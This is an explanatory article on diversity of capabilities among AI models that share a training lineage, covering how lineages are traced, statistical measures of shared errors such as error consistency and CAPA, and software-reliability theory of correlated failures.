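# Diversity of capabilities across AI systems that share a training lineage

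## What a training lineage is and what can differ within one

A training lineage is the chain of training steps and source models behind an AI system. Few developers start from scratch, because building a leading general-purpose system that way now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company will often train one large model, adapt it several times and sell the results as separate products. Other companies download the model and adapt it again, or train their own models on its answers. Many systems on the market therefore share part of their lineage, and researchers study how far such systems are good and bad at the same things. This matters to anyone who wants to use one model to check another's work, or who needs to know whether a fault in one product will appear in others.

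### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other material through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains broad information but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

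Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Much of it is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. The student need not share any weights with the teacher. A single training run can be both distillation and fine-tuning, because "distillation" refers to where the training material came from and "fine-tuning" refers to what happens to the weights.

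A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting values of the weights and the order of the training data. Repeating a run with a new seed produces a different model. Even an exact repetition, with the same seed, does not produce the same model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the scheduling of work on the chips and the rounding of decimal arithmetic introduce small variations, which compound over millions of training steps.

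Lineages can join as well as branch. Developers can merge several models by averaging their weights, and the merged model has all of them as parents.

### Degrees of relatedness

Two models can have almost everything in common or almost nothing. The table runs from the closest relation to the loosest.

| Relation | What the two share | What differs | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
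| Repeated samples from one set of weights | Everything in training | Chance in the choice of each word | The model's name, though not always what runs behind it |
| Siblings from one base model | Pretrained weights | Post-training | Often documented for downloadable models, seldom for closed ones |
| Reruns of one recipe with a new seed | Data, code and settings | The seed, and so all the weights | Only what the developer chooses to release |
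| Successive models from one developer | Methods and some data, sometimes a base | Varies, and may include the base | The order of release, seldom the base |
| Teacher and distilled student | The teacher's outputs | Often the base and the size | Only what the developer declares |
| Models that share only training data | Part of the data | Everything else | Named public datasets, rarely the full mix |

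The order reflects how much of their development two models share. Only experiments can show how similarly they behave. The placement of siblings and reruns is the most debatable, because siblings start from identical weights but are then trained differently, while reruns go through the same training but never share weights. Long and varied post-training could in principle make siblings differ more in behavior than reruns with different seeds do.

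A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This variation is the baseline for every other comparison. If two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, sampling alone could explain the difference. For this reason, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), a method for telling models apart by their one-word answers, uses at least eight answers from each model to nearly every question.

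Siblings can be very numerous. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. It has eighteen direct children, of which only five are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantised copies, meaning that someone rounded the weights to fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. A count of a model's descendants therefore overstates how many differently trained systems there are. (The "genetic similarity" that Laufer and colleagues measure is a similarity of licences, languages and other descriptive records, not of abilities.)

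The clearest case of reruns is *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) took five small model sizes from the Pythia suite, a set of openly documented language models, and trained each nine more times. They used the same code, settings and dataset and changed only the seeds. The ten models in the original suite are more loosely related. They range from 14 million to 12 billion weights and share a name, a recipe and a dataset, but each was trained separately and has no weights in common with the others.

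### What a name reveals

In everyday use, a model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for models that share a pretrained ancestor. The two usages often group models differently, because models with the same name can come from several bases, and developers can release a single base under different names.

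The Stable Diffusion image generators illustrate the first possibility. In the family tree that *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) draws from the developers' documentation, versions 1.4 and 1.5 are siblings descended from version 1.2, while the version 2 models and SDXL each have their own root. Distilled models can share a name and a teacher but have bases from different companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models on the outputs of its R1 model, using bases from Alibaba's Qwen series for some and Meta's Llama series for others. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's origin, compares examples of both kinds with their bases. A developer can also change the source of its base between versions. The company Writer names another lab's model, GLM-5.2, as the base of its Palmyra x6, but according to Parikh it has named none for the earlier Palmyra X5.

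The opposite case, one base under several names, has become common as companies and governments announce national models. Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN M3 is built on MiniMax M3 and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 on a DeepSeek model, and that a configuration file revealed the DeepSeek base within hours. Townsend's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026) describes research from the networking company Cisco, which likewise warns that a country-of-origin label can obscure which models a system was built on. Câmara, who makes the same complaint about "sovereign" models, has a commercial interest as the founder of a company that builds a competing design.

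### What outsiders can check

Downloadable models are the easiest to trace. A model's Hugging Face page can carry a public tag linking a fine-tuned model to its parent, but uploaders don't always fill these tags in. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of lineage and performance, places models with missing records in the same category as true base models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) identifies families partly by name. Such methods can treat unrelated models as related because they share a brand, or miss a real relationship because nobody declared it. If related models do behave more alike than unrelated ones, both errors make the difference look smaller than it is.

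Outsiders can see much less about closed models, which users reach only through a company's servers. Parikh describes a deployed model as "usually a name behind an API", the interface through which other programs send it requests. The provider may quantise the weights, add hidden instructions or change how long the model reasons, any of which can alter the answers without new training. Companies generally do not publish whether a new version starts from the old base model. The reasons, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, are that licences can forbid disclosure of the data, training methods can be trade secrets, and admissions can bring legal liability.

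Distillation is even harder to detect, since a developer can collect answers from a rival's model through its ordinary paid service. A joint congressional report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asserts that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. It also finds that much of the American use of Chinese downloadable models is hard to track, so records are incomplete for both countries' use of each other's models.

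The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which discloses part of a model's lineage. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, a provider must name any model already on the EU market that it modified, the large public datasets it used, and any marketed general-purpose model whose outputs it used to generate training data. In principle, this covers siblings, shared data and distillation, but there are considerable gaps. The template does not ask for the exact mix of data, and a company that builds two products on an unreleased base model has no marketed parent to name. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

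Few providers published summaries of their training content at first, but the number has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began on 2 August. That month OpenAI said it was publishing summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), and the count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80. The Lab, a research group in Dublin, had to search for the summaries, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that it found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages by accident.

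When documents don't show a model's descent, researchers try to infer it from the models themselves. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models' weights, which can distinguish common ancestry from similar behaviour but requires access to both sets of weights. Other tests need only the models' outputs. One, reviewed in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), compares two models' next-word predictions with those of models known to be unrelated. It can indicate that one model derives from the other, but not which came first. Parikh cautions that models can give similar answers without one descending from the other.

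Output tests can also lead to circular reasoning. A researcher who assigns models to a lineage because their answers match cannot then use those models to show that a shared lineage makes answers match. To test that claim, the researcher has to establish the lineage from documents, from the weights, or by training the models in an experiment.

### Level, profile and individual errors

Systems that share a training lineage may have similar capabilities in one sense and different capabilities in another. A system's capability level is its average performance over a set of tasks. Its capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses relative to that average. Systems can also be compared in more detail, by which questions each one gets wrong.

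Suppose that five models take a test of 100 questions, half arithmetic and half history.

| Model | Arithmetic (of 50) | History (of 50) | Total | How many of A's 20 errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | 80 | – |
| B | 45 | 35 | 80 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 80 | 0 |
| D | 35 | 45 | 80 | 10 |
| E | 35 | 25 | 60 | 20 |

Models A, B, C and D all have the same level, 80%. B fails on the same fifth of the questions as A, and C fails on an entirely different fifth, yet B and C have identical subject scores. D has the reverse of A's profile, as it is stronger in history than in arithmetic. E has a much lower level than A but the same profile, since both score 20 percentage points higher in arithmetic than in history.

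Whether the profile or the individual errors matter depends on the use. Someone who wants a model for history questions should look at the profile and choose D. Someone who wants a second opinion on A's answers should look at the individual errors. On every question A got wrong, B would repeat the wrong answer or, at best, give a different wrong one, while C would answer correctly.

A profile also depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks. A and C have the same profile by subject, but their strengths and weaknesses hardly overlap if each question counts as a separate task. One study can therefore be right that related models have similar profiles, and another can be right that they make different mistakes. In their work on reruns, van der Wal and colleagues record average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and, separately, how often two runs choose the same answer to the same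 question. Even unrelated models will share some errors by chance, and the formulas for overlap differ mainly in how they allow for that.

Researchers apply these measures in three comparisons. Comparing relatives with each other shows how much variety a lineage contains. Comparing relatives with unrelated systems shows whether the relatives' similarities come from their lineage, since some questions are hard for every model. "Unrelated" is a matter of degree, because most leading models use the same kind of network, the transformer, and models from rival companies may have learned from the same public web pages. Comparing AI systems with people gives the differences a familiar scale, but it requires care about what counts as one individual, because a hundred copies of a model share a single history of learning, unlike a hundred people.

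## How overlap in strengths and weaknesses is measured

Researchers measure overlap by giving several models the same questions and comparing the results. Some measures use only whether each answer was right. Others also use which wrong answer a model chose, or how much probability it gave to each option. Two measures can therefore rank the same pairs of models differently.

One example can illustrate all of these measures. Suppose models X and Y take a test of 100 questions, each with four options. Each model gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 12 of the questions, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option.

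| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 72 | 8 |
| X wrong | 8 | 12 |

### Measures for a pair of models

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models match. If a match means both are right or both are wrong, X and Y agree on (72 + 12) / 100 = 0.84 of the questions. If it means they choose the same option, they agree on (72 + 9) / 100 = 0.81. Both figures are high mainly because both models are usually right. Two models whose errors are independent will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if each scores 90% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but on 50% if each scores 50%.

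Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to remove this effect. They wanted to compare image-recognition networks with people, but the method works for any two test-takers. The first step is to calculate how often two independent test-takers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would match by luck:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

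Error consistency is the agreement above that level, divided by the largest amount there could be:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. A negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts. The formula applies Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters, to right-or-wrong marks. Because the formula uses only those marks, any two wrong answers count as a match. Error consistency for X and Y would still be 0.50 if they had chosen different wrong options on all 12 questions.

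A high score for error similarity does not prove that two systems work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

Error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of marks, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Statisticians also call it the phi coefficient. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, then:

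error correlation ρ = (joint error rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.50

This equals the error consistency because X and Y have the same error rate. When the rates differ, the correlation is further from zero than the error consistency. Both measures divide the excess of shared errors by an average of p₁(1 − p₂) and p₂(1 − p₁). Error consistency uses the arithmetic mean, and correlation uses the geometric mean. Neither measure depends on which wrong answers the models gave, and both are noisy on a short test. With 100 questions, two independent models will usually show a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2.

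*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. X and Y did so on 9 of the 12 questions they both missed, a rate of 0.75. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options, the expected rate would be 1/3. Correct answers do not enter the calculation, so a pair cannot score highly just by being accurate. But the rate does not show how often the two models err together. Two models that both missed only one question in 100 would score 1, the maximum, if they chose the same wrong option on it.

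*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) avoids this by dividing the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. X and Y score 9 / 28 = 0.32. This score is the share of those questions that both models miss (12 / 28 = 0.43) multiplied by the share of joint misses with the same answer (9 / 12 = 0.75). The two shares show whether a pair scores highly because the models miss the same questions or because they give the same wrong answer when they do.

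Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, puts right answers, wrong answers and probabilities into one number. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised it as an extension of error consistency. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, or how often the models would match if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is:

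expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (k − 1)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The second term spreads each model's remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then applies the same final step as error consistency, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. In that case Goel and colleagues give the chosen option a probability of 1 and every other option 0, which is a "one-hot" prediction. The observed agreement for X and Y is then 0.81, and the rest follows:

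expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.653

CAPA = (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

This is slightly below the error consistency of 0.50, mainly because the three questions with different wrong answers now count as disagreements. On a two-option test with one-hot predictions, CAPA and error consistency are identical. Free-form answers can be wrong in so many ways that Goel and colleagues set the probability of two models giving the same wrong answer by chance to zero. Doing the same for X and Y would raise their result to 0.47.

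The drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA then depends on how confident the models are as well as on how similar they are. Suppose a model gives 80% to the correct option on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly. Two exact copies of it would have observed and expected agreement of 0.653, so their CAPA would be 0, the same as for unrelated models. This matters for comparisons within a lineage because post-training can change a model's confidence. Goel and colleagues found that the probabilities of base models matched their accuracy well, while instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

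### Why a lower correlation can mean more shared errors

A person who uses one model to check another cares about how often both are wrong, and correlation is only part of the answer. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

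covariance = joint error rate − p₁p₂

Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 variable with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models that judge the same claims:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

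For X and Y this is 0.04 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.12, which matches the 12 shared errors. The first term, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each model is wrong. Replacing Y with a less similar but less accurate model lowers ρ and raises p₁p₂, so the total can increase.

The error rates also limit the correlation itself. Two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes, and if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable:

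max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

A correlation of 1 is therefore possible only when the error rates are equal. The table compares X with Y and two other models: Z, which makes 40 errors, and W, which makes 5.

| | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the second model | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Questions both miss | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| Identical wrong answers | 9 | 7 | 4 |
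| Raw agreement on the option | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Error consistency | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Highest correlation possible | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CAPA (one-hot) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Z looks the most different from X on every measure of overlap, but it shares the most errors with X because it makes so many. X also misses every question that W misses, so W's errors overlap with X's as much as possible. W is still the best checker for X because it correctly answers 15 of the 20 questions X gets wrong, compared with 8 for Y and 6 for Z.

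Gorbett and colleagues also report a normalised correlation, which is the correlation divided by the highest value that the error rates permit. It is 1 for X and W and 0.50 for the other two pairs. This measure is a better guide to how similar the models' weaknesses are, but a worse guide to which model to use as a checker. The joint error rate and the number of identical wrong answers are more informative for choosing a checker, since two different wrong answers at least show that one of the models is wrong.

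### Groups of models

A panel of five related models may carry little more information than one. The effective number of models puts a figure on this. If n models have the same error variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For m independent models it would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

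Five models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent ones. Ten such models are equivalent to 1.82, and a hundred to 1.98. The total stays below 1/ρ, here 2, however many models there are. The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble their neighbours.

The meaning of the result depends on what ρ measures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates it from errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from five models' yes-or-no votes on whether a piece of software involves cryptography. Models also vote alike when they are all correct, so an estimate from votes counts shared success as dependence, and the effective number is too low as a measure of shared error.

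Kish's formula uses a single average correlation, although some pairs of models may be much more correlated than others. Kohli checks the result with a second version, n / λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the models' correlation matrix. λ measures roughly how much of the models' variation follows a single shared pattern. It is 1 if all the models are independent and n if they are all identical. The two versions give the same answer when every pair has the same correlation.

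Kish's formula and the eigenvalue version give different effective numbers of models when a group contains near-copies. Suppose that three of five models always make the same errors and the other two err independently of them and of each other. The average correlation is 0.3, so Kish's formula gives 2.27, while the eigenvalue version gives 5 / 3 = 1.67. Tieman and Markou use a third version, the Vendi score, which uses all the eigenvalues and would give 2.59 here. None of these is 3, the number of distinct models in the group. Kish's figure is correct for a plain average of all five, in which each copy counts separately. Discarding two of the copies would leave three independent models, so the effective number depends on how the models are combined as well as on the models themselves.

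The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls it β and shows that any system that chooses one of the models' answers can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because when every model is wrong there is no right answer to choose. This limit applies whether the system chooses by vote or uses a program that picks the best model for each question.

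Pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models. Chen proves this with an example that fits on a test of four true-or-false questions:

| Question | Models wrong in case 1 | Models wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | P, Q and R |
| 2 | P and Q | P |
| 3 | P and R | Q |
| 4 | Q and R | R |

In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair of models shares one miss, so every pairwise correlation is exactly 0. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in case 1 and 25% in case 2, so a perfect selector would score 100% in case 1 and 75% in case 2. A majority vote would score 25% in case 1, where two models are wrong on three of the four questions, and 75% in case 2. The all-wrong rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well voting will work, even though it sets an upper limit on the vote's accuracy.

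Some researchers still predict the all-wrong rate from pairwise correlations, by assuming that each right-or-wrong mark depends on a hidden score with a bell-shaped distribution. The prediction needs the correlation between the hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, which is larger than the correlation between the marks. For X and Y it would be about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the marks. Chen reports mistakenly using the correlation between the marks in an earlier version of the analysis, which made the observed all-wrong rate on one mathematics test look 32 times higher than predicted, when the correct figure was about 2.5 times.

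All-wrong rates have practical drawbacks too. They can only fall or stay the same as a group grows, so rates for groups of different sizes are not comparable. They are also imprecise because they count rare events. If at least one model answers each of 100 questions correctly, the true all-wrong rate could still be as high as 3.6%, by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval that Chen uses. On multiple-choice tests, the rates can also miss questions to which no model knows the answer, because some models in a large group will guess correctly. Ten models that guessed independently on four-option questions would all be wrong only 5.6% of the time.

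### Factor analysis

The measures so far mostly compare individual errors. To compare capability profiles, researchers more often start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test). They can then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden dimensions that could account for the scores.

The analyst first calculates how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across the models, then gives each benchmark a loading, which is its correlation with a hidden factor. If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics and coding benchmarks and 0.8 for history and law benchmarks, mathematics and coding should correlate at 0.81, history and law at 0.64, and every other pair at 0.72.

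If the actual correlations fit this pattern, one general factor is enough, and each model's score on it is close to its capability level. If history and law instead correlate at 0.80 and the other correlations stay the same, one factor cannot reproduce the table, so the analyst would add a second factor on which history and law both load. A model's scores on these additional factors describe its profile. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, so the general factor in the example accounts for 81% of the variation in mathematics scores.

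The result depends on which models are in the table. If they range from tiny to very large, they will differ mostly in overall ability, and the general factor will dominate. The same benchmarks might show a much weaker general factor among siblings of similar overall ability. Including many related models can also distort the result. If twenty rows are fine-tunes of one base model, a quirk they inherited may look like a general dimension of ability.

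The same approach can be used on individual questions, but it produces misleading factors more easily there. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, analysed right-or-wrong marks for 24 models. In one table of 391 questions, random noise alone would produce an eigenvalue of about 25, so a smaller one is not evidence of a real pattern. Even a second eigenvalue above that level need not indicate a second ability. Questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly with each other than with easier or harder ones, which creates an extra factor even when the models differ only in overall skill. In Ali's simulations of models with a single skill, the second eigenvalue was typically about 28. Ali therefore compared the real data with these simulations and looked for a second ability only where the data exceeded them.

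### Overlap that comes from the test

Some questions are harder than others, which creates overlap that chance correction does not remove. A test might have 60 questions that no model misses and 40 that each model has an independent 50% chance of missing. Two models would each make about 20 errors and share about 10. Their error correlation would be 0.375, although nothing connects them except the difficulty of the questions. X and Y, with 12 shared errors, would be only slightly more alike. Kohli allows for difficulty by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty and recalculating the correlation. The difficulty ratings are based on disagreement among 100 human annotators, so they may not identify questions that are hard only for machines.

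Accuracy can confound comparisons even after the corrections. Related models often have similar accuracy, which permits a higher correlation, so greater overlap among them may be partly due to that similarity. Tieman and Markou control for this by holding constant each pair's average accuracy and the difference in accuracy between its two models.

Another problem is that the chance rate of 0.33 for X and Y assumes all three wrong options are equally tempting, while many questions contain one that reflects a common mistake. If models that err choose that option 80% of the time and the others 10% each, two independent models will match on 66% of their joint errors (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which makes the observed 75% much less striking. CAPA is less sensitive to this because most of the chance agreement in the example is on right answers, and the same change would lower it only from 0.45 to 0.43.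 Tieman and Markou estimate the baseline from the wrong answers of all the other models in their study. This works well if those models are unrelated to the pair, but if many of them are relatives, the baseline will include some of the similarity that the study is meant to detect.

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong on four of the nine questions where X and Y chose the same "wrong" option, and both models were right on those four. With a corrected key, each model has 16 errors. They miss 8 of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 5 of them. The error correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the same-wrong-answer rate from 0.75 to 0.63 and CAPA from 0.45 to 0.34. The problem is worst for strong models on easy tests, because they make few errors and faults in the key can account for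 a large part of them.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key. They show models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims share an error, whichever claim is false. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the joint error rate, but it can be far too low because it misses pairs where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which involves no contradiction.

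A model's preference for certain answer letters can look like a gap in its knowledge. Ali gave the 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and asked each question four times with the options moved to different letters. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. It did well on questions whose correct answer was "A" and worse than random guessing on the others, so it seemed to know the answers to only the first group.

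With the answer options in their original order, Ali found a strong second pattern in the models' errors, beyond overall skill. When the options were reordered, the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer and had almost nothing to do with the content of the question. Much of the pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B. Removing that model lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, a level that a single skill plus guessing could explain. Removing any other model left it between 47.1 and 52.4.

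Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. Most of the extra pattern disappeared, and the statistical evidence for the rest was borderline. The rest vanished whenever Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives (successive releases or fine-tunes), but persisted when Ali removed five other models at random. Later checks pointed to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that these relatives fail together on particular questions, but Ali did not test why, and chose some of the analyses after seeing the data.

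Shared seeds and prompts can create similar patterns within a single model. A seed fixes the random numbers the software uses to draw an answer. In 12 sets of repeated runs where every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign that particular questions were right or wrong together. Patterns appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because a random number that favoured "B" on one question also favoured it on others. They also appeared when the questions in a run shared worked examples in the prompt. One model tended to copy the answer letters from those examples. Researchers who test two models with the same prompt could likewise mistake a shared reaction to the prompt for a shared weakness.

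### Treating pairs as independent data

The 38 models that Tieman and Markou tested form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. An unusual model affects all 37 of its pairs, so the 703 pairs are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are. In a study of groups of three, Chen found that this mistake made the margin of error about three times too narrow.

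The usual remedy is to resample whole models. Tieman and Markou draw a random set of models from their list, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result from the pairs in that set. They do this 2,000 times to see how much the result varies. For questions about lineage, even this may understate the uncertainty, since ten siblings from one base are not ten independent examples of how siblings behave. A more cautious analysis would resample whole lineages, but many studies include only a handful.

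## Theoretical reasons for expecting related systems to fail together

Even unconnected systems can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this effect in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs, so they needed to know how often several versions would fail at once. The same mathematics helps separate shared failures due to question difficulty from those due to shared lineage.

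### Common difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models writing a program as drawing at random from the population of all programs that a development process could produce. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of the population that fails on x. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this work, calls θ the difficulty function. For AI, the process could be a training recipe and the draws could be reruns with new seeds.

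If two programs are independent draws, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs, written E[θ²]. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two systems failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The rate for independently developed systems is higher by Var(θ), which is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so their failures are almost never independent.

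Suppose that systems from one process have a 0.01 chance of failing on 90% of inputs and a 0.5 chance on the other 10%:

average failure rate = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

rate if failures were independent = 0.059² = 0.0035

actual joint failure rate = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251

The two systems fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one system fails, the input has an 85% chance of being hard (0.05 / 0.059), which raises the other system's chance of failing from 5.9% to 43%. The error correlation is 0.39, although neither system influenced the other.

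Difficulty also limits the benefit of voting. In the example, a majority vote among three systems would fail on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 1.0% if failures were independent. Adding voters would barely help, because half of all systems fail on each hard input. If 60% failed on those inputs, a larger panel would do worse than a single system. In one of their own illustrations, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

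These results are averages over all the pairs that a process could produce. A particular pair may share no failures, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to getting two heads from a fair coin. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can seldom estimate θ for a new project, because they would need many independent versions of the same program. AI makes versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 usable programs from AI agents and traced many of their shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

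### What a shared lineage adds

The model so far has a single θ, but different methods may make different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each development method its own difficulty function. If A and B are two methods, a system from each will fail together at the rate:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

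The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller were thinking of methods such as different programming languages or testing regimes, but A and B could also be two training lineages.

Suppose both lineages have the failure rates in the example, and half of each lineage's hard inputs are also hard for the other.

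| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Chance that both fail | Contribution to the joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both lineages | 5% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Hard for only one | 10% | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Easy for both | 85% | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0131 |

Two systems from different lineages fail together at a rate of about 0.013, compared with about 0.025 for two systems from the same lineage. If the lineages shared no hard inputs, the cross-lineage rate would be 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, which is lower than if the systems failed independently.

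The within-lineage rate of 0.0251 therefore has three parts. Independent failures would produce 0.0035, difficulty common to both lineages adds 0.0096, and difficulty specific to one lineage adds 0.0120, which is the only part due to lineage. The error correlation is 0.39 within a lineage and 0.17 between the two lineages.

Mixing lineages helps on average. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair cannot exceed the average of the rates for two A systems and two B systems, because

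E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²] − 2E[θ_A θ_B] = E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

and an average of squares cannot be negative. But low accuracy can outweigh low overlap here too, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. If B failed on half of all inputs regardless of difficulty, A and B would fail together on 0.059 × 0.5 = 3.0% of inputs, more than two A systems do.

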